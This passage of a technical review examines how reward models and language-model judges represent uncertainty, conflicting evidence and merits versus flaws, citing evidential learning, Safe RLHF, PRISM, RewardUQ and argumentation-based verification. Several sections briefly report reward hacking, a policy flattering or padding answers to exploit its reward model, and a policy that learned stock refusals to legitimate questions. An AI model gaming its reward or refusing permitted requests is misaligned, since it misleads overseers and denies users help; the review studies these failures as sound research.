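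A regulariser prevents this, but its weight largely determines how uncertain the learner is. The researchers measured uncertainty on a scale from 0, for complete certainty, to about 10, for complete ignorance. After the same 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, uncertainty was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 4.9 with a weight of 0.1 and 8.2 with a weight of 10. With a weight of 0.1, uncertainty was almost the same for a coin that landed on one side only 5% of the time as for the fair coin. Bengs and colleagues considered lowering the weight as the amount of data grows, but objected that the uncertainty would then be under external control.

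*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) continues the argument by setting out the conditions under which a loss would reward honest reports of uncertainty. The existing losses do not meet them. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues compared the learned distributions with a reference based on how much predictions should vary from one training sample to another, and found that they didn't match. They acknowledge that the numbers may still rank inputs by familiarity, which is enough for many applications. But a developer who wants to act whenever vacuity exceeds 0.5 needs the value itself to be accurate.

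Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what the networks learn. (They also found an error in the 2022 proofs, which treated the entropy of a single point as zero instead of minus infinity.) For a widely used group of losses, with a flat starting distribution and a regulariser of weight λ, training pushes the parameters towards

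α_k = 1 + (true share of labels in class k) / λ

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. With λ at 0.1, the total evidence is always 10. The target is (9, 1) if 90% of raters approve of an answer and (5, 5) if they are evenly split. Vacuity is 0.17 in both cases, whether the network learned from a hundred labels or a million. Lowering λ to 0.01 multiplies the evidence by ten without any new data. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on images, accuracy rose as they enlarged the training set, but the measured uncertainty hardly changed.

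The formula does not apply exactly to Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss, though a similar argument does. For two classes, it covers the loss that Hong and colleagues use. With λ at 0.1 and eight demonstrations, the total evidence for every pair should be 80. The target is (80, 0) for a pair on which all raters agree and (40, 40) for one on which they divide evenly. With one demonstration, the total is 10. Hong and colleagues' theorem gives the same totals for a single label, and they present it as a safeguard against extreme scores.

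If the model reached these targets, then for a given number of demonstrations, its confidence would add no information beyond its predicted preference. This is the fixed-total case in Opoku and Banahene's first theorem, where the net score already determines the conflict. The λ/N schedule makes the model more confident as demonstrations accumulate, which is sensible, but it is the external control that Bengs and colleagues objected to. It also sets the same target for eight irrelevant demonstrations as for eight relevant ones.

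A real network uses the same parameters for all its inputs and won't reach every target, so its total evidence may still vary in useful ways. Shen and colleagues think this explains why evidential networks often succeed at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Training raises the total on familiar inputs, but it may stay lower on others. In their tests, detection improved whenever they lowered λ, which suggests the total works as a familiarity score that developers can tune. Hong and colleagues' preference tests use μ, so they don't show whether τ falls on unfamiliar pairs.

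Shen and colleagues address this by training several models on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The reported uncertainty falls where more data makes the models agree. This network was among the best at both detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong predictions, but training the extra models requires more computation.

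### The debate in 2026

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the method as a form of generalised Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian updating, each label adds 1 to the count for its class. The generalised version lets a label add a different amount, called the temperature, which is the inverse of λ. The network then predicts a suitable count for each input. On this view, vacuity measures how spread out the probabilities are for one input, rather than uncertainty about the network's parameters. They accept that vacuity doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited data.

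This makes the method more coherent but doesn't make vacuity more useful for a reward model. If 100 people rate the same answer, ordinary updating adds 100 to the counts. With λ at 0.1, the total in the evidential network's target stays at 10. Developers deciding whether to pay for more ratings need a quantity that depends on how many they already have.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Guessing* that minimising the average log loss leads to solutions like those of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. They argue that a measure of uncertainty is valid only if it falls as an example approaches the optimum of the loss. They prefer to measure the gap between the evidence for the target class and the evidence for the others. With two classes, that gap is close to a net score, so if they are right, training mainly shapes a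 quantity that an ordinary reward model already has.

McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, tested whether vacuity can reveal unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), questions. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a language model on four-option science questions and reported that it gave much higher vacuity to questions from other collections. But their code counted five options for questions from one collection, ARC, though 99.5% of them have four. Vacuity is K/S, where K is the number of options, so the extra option made those questions look more unfamiliar.

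When McNamara reran that code with the standard evidential method, the AUC for ARC's easier questions was 0.855 with five options and 0.546 with four, where 0.5 is chance. For university and school mathematics questions, which differ much more from the training data, the AUC was still 0.918 after the correction.

The counting error matters little for comparisons, which always have two outcomes. It could matter more if a developer combined data with and without a "tie" option, because adding an unused third class to the (9, 9) example raises its vacuity from 0.10 to 0.14.

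The weak result on similar questions is more worrying because a policy in training usually moves away from familiar text gradually, and an answer that exploits the reward model may look like an ordinary one with more padding or flattery. McNamara's results suggest that vacuity might detect a sudden change of subject but miss this kind of drift. However, ARC may have been too familiar to be a fair test, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to open-ended answers.

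### What preference data would have to record

Bengs and colleagues' objection is especially strong for comparisons, because developers often have only one vote on each pair. A network can then learn how divided people are only by treating similar pairs as repeats of the same pair. Repeated votes on each pair would help. Bengs and colleagues note that if training compared predictions with observed proportions rather than single labels, it would clearly favor a distribution concentrated around the true proportion.

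Even then, the evidence would concern only the overall verdict. The network would need separate labels for merits and flaws, with a Beta distribution for each, to learn about both. An answer could then score high on both without the regulariser penalising either as misleading.

A developer could check the amounts of evidence by repeating Shen and colleagues' experiment on a reward model. They would train it on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons with the same λ and see whether vacuity falls for a fixed set of test pairs. Adding comparisons about only one subject, such as drug interactions, would be more informative, because vacuity should then fall mainly for test pairs about that subject.

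## Experiments with reward models that output more than one number

Researchers have tested many reward models with extra outputs. Some score helpfulness and harm separately. Others describe how much people disagree about a response, or how uncertain the model is about its own score. None of these outputs exactly measures evidence for or against a response, but the experiments give some idea of what a second number can add. An improvement may not come from the extra output itself, because a model that has one usually also gets extra labels, extra parameters or an extra penalty in training, and any of these could be the cause.

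### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Their raters checked each response against 14 categories of harm, marked it as safe or unsafe, and then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness.

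The helpfulness model, which they called the reward model, used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model, whose score C rises with harm, also learned from the safety labels:

loss = −log sigmoid(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − the sum over both responses of log sigmoid(s × C(response))

Here s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The second term pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. In effect, it compares each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe. This gives the cost model a fixed zero, which comparisons between real responses alone can't supply. In tests on data from all three rounds of training, a cost model classified 86% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe and ranked 70% of pairs correctly by harm.

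During policy training, the algorithm maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a limit. It trains the policy on reward − λ × cost, raising λ when the policy is too harmful and lowering it when the policy is safe enough. So the policy still learns from one net score at any moment, but the weight on harm changes. After three rounds, the share of responses that raters judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%.

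Dai and colleagues ran two comparisons that help explain the improvement. In one, they repeated the first round with raters who gave only one overall preference for each pair. These raters agreed with each other 62% of the time, compared with 69% for separate judgments of helpfulness and 67% for safety. The resulting policy became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under the full method. Clearer labels may explain part of the difference, but this policy also had no cost model or adjustable weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports better results from separate preferences than from single ones, but its comparison likewise changed both the labels and the training method.

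The other comparison kept both models and replaced λ with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low or high ones sacrificed harmlessness or helpfulness, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is a real advantage of keeping the scores apart until the policy is in training, since a developer can't reweigh two qualities that the reward model has already merged. (A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.)

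The limit on harm applies only to the average cost. If the limit is zero, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 would pass, because their average is −0.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises the related objection that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the safety constraint.

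Reward and cost also differ from support and opposition because harm is only one kind of flaw. A harmless factual error lowers an answer's helpfulness score, so that score still combines merits and flaws.

### One, two or three heads

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test, using chatbots that handle images as well as text. Six models wrote responses, and GPT-4o scored each response for helpfulness and harmlessness on scales from −2 to 2. GPT-4o also set the weight of each quality based on the question, with all the weight on helpfulness for a harmless question and all of it on harmlessness for an explicitly dangerous one. The overall score was the weighted sum.

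The researchers then trained three reward models on these data, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The reward models had different heads, the small output networks that turn the main network's internal activity into scores.

| Design | How it produces the reward | Accuracy on pairs at least 2 points apart | Policy's helpfulness win rate | Policy's harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
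| Single | One head predicts the overall score | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% |
| Sequential | Two heads predict helpfulness and harmlessness, then a small network combines their scores | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Parallel | Three heads, trained together, predict helpfulness, harmlessness and the overall score | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The win rates come from the BeaverTails-V benchmark and compare each trained policy with the original model, so 50% means no improvement. The policy trained with the single head learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate questions.

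The gaps are large, but they don't show that the policy benefited from two numbers. In the parallel design, the policy learns only from the head that predicts the overall score, so deleting the helpfulness and harmlessness heads after the reward model was trained would not change policy training. The extra labels must have helped by shaping the network that the heads share. Wen and colleagues offer a proof that relies on this mechanism. Each additional label that correlates with the overall score adds information about the shared parameters, which makes the estimate of the overall score more accurate. The same argument would apply to extra labels for clarity or factual accuracy.

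Only the sequential design computes the reward from two separate numbers, and it did much worse than the parallel design. A likely reason is that its combining network receives the two scores but not the question. Suppose a response gets 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. If the question calls for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the overall score should be 0.8, and if it calls for the reverse, the score should be −0.8. The combining network has to give the same reward in both cases.

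The parallel policy's results are identical to those of the full Pragma-VL system, which is also trained to recognise risks in images before reinforcement learning begins. If the other two policies lacked that training, it accounts for part of the parallel policy's lead. It can't account for most of the lead over the single-head policy, because a version of Pragma-VL without the training still had win rates of 58.5% and 65.1%.

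GPT-4o's scoring scales can also hide conflicting evidence. Its instructions allow a helpfulness score of 0 for an answer that omits critical information, is too vague to be useful, or is correct but shows little effort. The drug-interaction answer and the vague answer could therefore both get 0, and only the harmlessness score would distinguish them.

### Disagreement between people

Other researchers have used the extra outputs to describe how judgments of a response vary. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's income or the question the rater was answering. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly well-off users. The chatbot learns to say little about the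 Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, because most users would rather read about something else. The paper proves that an ordinary reward model ranks responses by how often they would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking ignores how much a response matters to the people who prefer it.

Their reward models predict a range of possible scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution:

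P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Forced comparisons can constrain σ, although they can't constrain the total of support and opposition. A response with a large σ sometimes loses even to a very poor one. Suppose a response has a μ of 2 and a σ of 3, and its rivals each have a σ of 1. It beats a rival with a μ of 0 about 74% of the time and a rival with a μ of −4 about 97% of the time. If its σ were only 1 and it still won 74% of the first contests, it would win more than 99.9% of the second. The inference does depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

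The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters compared half of the response pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward models received no label showing which half a pair came from. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

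| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same model, scored cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same model, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring uses the bottom 1% point of a response's distribution, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ.

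This is the best evidence so far that a second output can carry useful information. All five rows use the same comparisons, so extra labels can't explain the difference. Without cautious scoring, both new models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary one did, so the benefit came from using the spread rather than from a generally better fit. However, the experiment measured only which responses the reward models preferred, and the researchers didn't train a policy on them.

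Records of what each rater was judging would probably help more. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that a developer could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine them, as Dai and colleagues did, but note that the necessary records often don't exist.

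### What a mean and a variance can hide

HH-RLHF is an unusually favourable case for this method because its raters were divided in much the same way as those in the following example. Suppose half of the raters of the drug-interaction answer consider only its merits and score it 0.9, while the other half consider only the omission and score it −0.7. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.8. Their sum is 0.9, which is the support, and the standard deviation minus the mean is 0.7, which is the opposition. So when each rater sees one side and the raters split evenly, the mean and standard deviation contain the same information as support and opposition.

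The correspondence fails if the conflict occurs within each person or if the raters lack information.

| Raters | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half see only the merits, half only the omission | 0.9 and −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Everyone sees both and weighs them | 0.2 from everyone | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nobody knows the subject, so everyone guesses | 0.9 and −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A developer who saw a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 wouldn't know whether to fix the answer or find someone who understands it. If everyone weighed both sides, the developer would see no sign of conflict.

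### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of ratings from 75 countries, added eight heads to an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and a separate router weights the heads based on the prompt. Differences between the heads' means are supposed to capture conflicting preferences, while the standard deviations are supposed to capture uncertainty.

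A mixture of heads can show how much of the variance comes from opposed opinions. Its overall variance is the average of the heads' variances plus the variance of their means. If two equally weighted heads have means of 0.9 and −0.7 and standard deviations of 0.3, the overall variance is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. A single head could output the same overall mean of 0.1 and variance of 0.73, but those two numbers wouldn't show that 0.64 of the variance came from the difference between the heads' means.

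The heads did learn to rank responses differently. One of the test datasets, RPR, pairs each comparison with another in which a different criterion reverses the preference. On these data, the heads split into two groups with strongly opposed rankings, even though they received no information about which criterion applied.

The standard deviations are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues train each head with the approximation

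P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)))

Suppose a head scores A 2 points above B, but the rater chose B. If both scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3, the lowest value allowed, the loss is 2.07. If both have a σ of 3, the loss falls to 1.11. A head can therefore reduce its loss on labels that contradict it by raising σ, which Zhou and colleagues describe as admitting ignorance. They also found that the average σ was 25% higher on an unfamiliar benchmark than on data like the training data. A high σ could therefore still mean either that the labels conflict or that the response is unfamiliar.

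The next table compares the accuracy of PRISM, a single Bradley-Terry head, and MiCRo, an earlier model with several heads and a router.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 76.3% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 68.6% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% | 90.2% | 70.8% |
| PRISM | 79.1% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 72.9% |

PRISM's biggest gain over the single head is 17 points, on RPR, but MiCRo gains 16 points there. Both models with routers were also trained on labels that describe the context of a comparison, and the single head was not. RPR's preferences are ambiguous without that context, so the single head was unlikely to predict them well. PRISM leads MiCRo, which used the same training data, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. That lead is a better guide to what the predicted uncertainty adds, though the two models also differ in other ways.

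Zhou and colleagues then used several versions of the reward to train policies. One version used the means and standard deviations of all the heads. Another used the same heads and router but kept only the weighted average of the means. These are the policies' scores on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult prompts:

| Reward | Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1.2 | 2.55 | 12.7 |
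| Single head | 2.3 | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Weighted average of means | 3.05 | 6.15 | 19.2 |
| Means and standard deviations | 3.75 | 6.55 | 20.2 |

Most of the improvement on the two Llama models came from using several heads and a router. Including the standard deviations added between 0.4 and 1 point, and the researchers give no error bars. On the training task, the single-head policy's win rate rose early and then collapsed, a typical sign of reward hacking, while the full version stayed stable.

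The stability may have another cause, because the full version also compares each response with a baseline response and caps the reward smoothly, while the weighted average does neither. With a smooth cap, extremely high scores bring little extra reward, which could discourage a policy from chasing them whatever the reward model. A fair test would therefore cap the weighted average too. The formula printed in the paper's appendix also squares the differences between the response's means and the baseline's, so it would reward a response as much for being worse than the baseline as for being better. The code presumably corrects this, since the policies improved, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check.

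### Error bars on the score

A third option for the second number is an error bar, which reflects a shortage of data. A shortage of data and noise in raters' votes can produce the same total variance. Suppose all the reward models that fit the data predict a 50% chance that a rater will prefer A to B. The variance of the next vote is then 0.25, and all of it comes from noise in the votes. If half of these models instead predict a 100% chance and the other half predict 0%, the variance is still 0.25, but all of it comes from the shortage of data.

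*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The first trains several small, separate heads, and the second trains several sets of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters throughout the network. Both measure how far the resulting scores differ. The third randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the score varies. The fourth uses a Bayesian final layer and calculates how tightly the training data constrain its parameters.

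Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The researchers ranked the methods with a measure that adds credit for predictions that are confident and right and subtracts a penalty for those that are confident and wrong:

(share confident and right) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (share confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

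where a is the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of comparisons might be confident and right on 40% and confident and wrong on 2%. It would score 0.42. An equally accurate model that was always confident would score 0.40, although its errors would come without warning. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide for a developer whose main concern is to avoid confident mistakes.

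The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the group of small heads did better on one dataset. Model size and starting point made the most difference. Methods that keep the main network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model rather than as a general language model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Most earlier studies started from general language models, so their results may reflect that choice more than their method of estimating uncertainty.

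The arbitrary zero of Bradley-Terry scores is a problem here too, because two heads can agree on every comparison while one scores every response 5 points higher than the other. The gap between their scores then looks like great uncertainty when there is none. *RewardUQ* uses a penalty to keep each head's scores centred near zero, and notes that researchers often overlook this step.

The study didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show whether better error bars lead to better chatbots. The fifty pharmacists all agreed on the drug-interaction answer, so even perfect error bars wouldn't show the conflict in it.

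### The missing test

No published reward model appears to output belief masses, or separate amounts of evidence for and against a single response. Hong and colleagues' Beta model separates the two only when comparing a pair of responses. The closest design outside preference learning is in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026), which describes classifiers with several heads that each output evidence for every class. Each head converts its evidence into belief masses and an uncommitted mass, using the same formulas as Sensoy and colleagues' networks. A natural next step would be a reward model with one head that assesses a response's merits and another that assesses its flaws.

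A direct test would have to separate the value of richer labels from the value of keeping two outputs. A researcher could collect ratings of merits and flaws for one set of responses and train two reward models of equal size. One would learn only the net score, while the other would also learn to predict merits and flaws, as in Wen and colleagues' parallel design. If both models pass only a net score to the policy, any difference in the results comes from the labels' effect on training. The researcher could then train a third policy with the second reward model, using its merit and flaw scores to send conflicted answers for repair and poorly understood ones to an expert. If the first two policies' training data got the same amount of repair and expert attention on randomly chosen answers, any further gain would come from keeping the merit and flaw scores separate.

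Some of the data may already exist in HelpSteer3-Principle, the dataset that Zhou and colleagues used to train their policies. It contains 33,905 judgments of whether a response satisfies a principle such as clarity or accuracy. Where several judgments cover the same response, counting the "yes" and "no" verdicts separately would give a rough measure of the evidence for and against it.

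## Language models that weigh arguments for and against

A developer without a reward model that has separate outputs for merits and flaws can still ask a language model to write out the arguments on each side. Language models already judge other models' responses, and developers use their scores as rewards. Most research on judges that weigh both sides comes from fact-checking, where the model decides whether a claim is true. These experiments show whether written arguments improve verdicts, and whether the arguments on both sides affect the judge's answer.

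### Supports, attacks and a final strength

Computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, represents a debate as a graph. In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, links show which arguments support or attack which others, and each argument has a base score from 0 to 1 that measures its strength before the others are considered. A rule then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its supporters and attackers.

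For the drug-interaction answer, the claim at the root of the graph is "this is a good answer". We can give it a neutral base score of 0.5. The physician's praise supports it with a strength of 0.9, and the pharmacist's objection attacks it with a strength of 0.7.

The usual rule in work with language models is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which dates from 2016. It first combines the strengths v1, v2 and so on of the arguments on each side:

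combined strength = 1 − (1 − v1)(1 − v2)…

Two supporting arguments of 0.5 each give 0.75, and a side with no arguments gets 0. The rule then moves the base score b towards 1 or towards 0, depending on which side is stronger:

if support is at least as strong as attack: b + (1 − b) × (support − attack)

if attack is stronger: b − b × (attack − support)

The drug-interaction answer gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.6. The vague answer, with support of 0.2 and no attack, also gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Changing the base score b wouldn't separate them, because both would get b + 0.2(1 − b). When b is 0.5, the rule reduces to (1 + support − attack)/2, the same rescaled net score that Yager's rule for belief functions gave.

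Other rules have the same limitation. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) writes DF-QuAD as a function of a single difference between the two sides. It does the same for quadratic energy, a rule that adds up the strengths on each side. Quadratic energy gives both medical answers 0.52. The graph still contains the 0.9 and the 0.7, so a developer can read them before the last step discards them.

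A graph can also contain arguments about arguments, which two totals can't represent. Suppose someone replies to the pharmacist that the drug's label already carries the warning, and this reply has a strength of 0.5. The pharmacist's objection then weakens to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the answer's strength rises to 0.78.

However, a graph with more levels has more places where a conflict can be lost. *PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) builds graphs from reviews of scientific papers to predict whether a conference would accept each paper. Sentences in a review support or attack aspects of the paper, such as clarity or novelty, and each aspect then supports or attacks acceptance. An aspect with strength s passes on 2 × |s − 0.5|. If novelty starts at 0.5 and receives praise of 0.9 and criticism of 0.7, its strength is 0.6, and it passes on 0.2 of support. A strong dispute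 about novelty can therefore affect the decision in the same way as mild praise.

The combining step also treats arguments as independent, as Dempster's rule does, so rewordings of the same argument would each add support. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pools arguments from three language models and reduces this problem by merging those with similar meanings.

### Whether written arguments improve verdicts

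In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had language models build these graphs. They prompt a model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, and the model can decline if it has no convincing argument. In a separate prompt, they have the model rate each argument from 0% to 100%, and they use the ratings as base scores. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if that strength exceeds 0.5.

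The claim's starting score can be 0.5, so that only the arguments determine the final score, or it can be the model's own confidence that the claim is true. One example claim was that Spain once banned the works of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. These scores imply a starting score of about 0.71, so the arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

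The accuracy figures show the same pattern. Each dataset has 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason step by step before answering.

| Claims and model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Arguments alone | Confidence and arguments |
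|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

Arguments alone did worse than every simpler method in the table. Adding them to the model's confidence changed accuracy by at most 2 points in the table, and by anywhere from −4 to +4 points across all the models in the study. The model's confidence alone therefore accounts for nearly all the accuracy in the last column. The models are more than two years old, and newer ones may write and rate arguments better.

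*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) got better results by using arguments to choose between competing answers. Three instances of GPT-4o mini each propose an answer and then write arguments that support or attack the proposals. A coordinating model assigns the base scores, and the system selects the answer with the highest final strength. The next table compares ARGORA with a single direct answer and with the best of four simpler methods, which are direct and step-by-step prompting, each used once or with a majority vote over three attempts.

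| Benchmark | Single direct answer | Best simpler method | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.8% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 79.6% | 82.2% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.2% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 39.4% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 61.2% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
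| MuSR, team allocation | 53.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |

The gain on TruthfulQA is substantial. The other differences are at most about 3 points on a few hundred questions each, so some could be chance. ARGORA also makes many more calls to the model than a vote over three attempts. When the three instances disagreed, weighing the arguments corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks. Jin and colleagues also let an outside judge, which doesn't see the graph's scores, overrule the result under certain conditions. This changed accuracy by half a point or less.

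Training can improve the argument scores, but may also make them less meaningful. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score arguments so that the final strength would match the correct verdict. A strength of at least two thirds counts as "true", at most one third as "false", and anything in between as "uncertain". Both medical answers, at 0.6, would be "uncertain". On 750 claims, accuracy rose from 58.5% with the untrained scorer to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of a model trained to give verdicts directly.

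However, the trained scorer was worse at ranking arguments by quality: its correlation with the intended ranking was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the untrained scorer. Extra training on rankings and on reworded arguments raised the correlation to 0.92. Accuracy then fell back to 58.4% on these claims but held up on a second dataset. A final verdict, like a forced comparison, constrains only the gap between the two sides, so many sets of argument scores fit it equally well.

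### Correcting a verdict

Even when a graph doesn't improve accuracy, it lets people dispute a verdict and see the effect, which researchers call contestability. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of an argument against it never increases it. The same holds for adding arguments. In one of their examples, the system labelled a true claim false because a fallacious argument against it had a score of 0.9. Reducing that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict. A user who tells a chatbot that its reasoning is wrong has no such guarantee, since the chatbot might repeat its answer or change it for an unrelated reason.

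If the pharmacist learns that the patient takes no other drugs and cuts the score of the objection to the medical answer from 0.7 to 0.1, the answer's strength rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the record shows why. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) provides a web page for such corrections, with a slider for each argument's score, buttons for adding supporting and attacking arguments, and a way to upload trusted documents.

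Under this guarantee, a correction can still have no effect. If one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1, and adding more supporting arguments doesn't change it. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

ARGORA also measures how much each argument matters by removing it and recalculating the answer's final strength. This reveals conflict that can't be seen from the final strength alone. Removing the pharmacist's objection raises the drug-interaction answer from 0.6 to 0.95, while removing the physician's praise instead lowers it to 0.15. The vague answer also starts at 0.6, but removing the only remark in its favour lowers it to 0.5.

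These checks explain the calculation exactly, but not the scores that go into it. Each argument's rating is itself a single number from a language model, and it can depend on wording. In the 2026 experiments, Freedman and colleagues found that an untrained scorer's ratings of reworded versions of the same argument had a variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of 0.11. If errors of that size affected the praise and the objection independently, the net score of 0.2 would have a standard deviation of 0.16. Ng and colleagues use a separate model, in the style of a reward model, to rate the arguments, so that no model grades its own arguments. That may reduce bias, but each rating could still hide merits and flaws within one argument.

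### Judges that see both sides and choose one

Most judges read the evidence and write the verdict themselves instead of applying a fixed rule. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found that these verdicts often don't reflect conflicts in the evidence, even when "conflicting" is a permitted verdict.

Xu used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators had collected evidence about each claim. The annotators labelled 150 claims as conflicting, 35 as having insufficient evidence, and 100 as supported or refuted. The judges could give any of these four verdicts and saw all the annotators' evidence, so they didn't depend on a search that could have missed one side. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, or low oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges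 answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The table shows how often judges chose "supported" or "refuted" when the label was one of the other two. The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini decided by majority vote.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence | Insufficient evidence | Conflicting evidence, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-judge panel | 18.7% | 17.1% | not tested |
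| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

The standard prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. It listed four situations that call for it, instructed the judges not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. The judges chose a side on about six in ten conflicting claims when given the neutral prompt, which only named and briefly explained the four verdicts. The standard prompt prevented 23 to 57 of these errors per judge, but it also led each judge to label 2 to 15 more one-sided claims "conflicting". Part of the improvement may therefore come from the judges using the label more freely.

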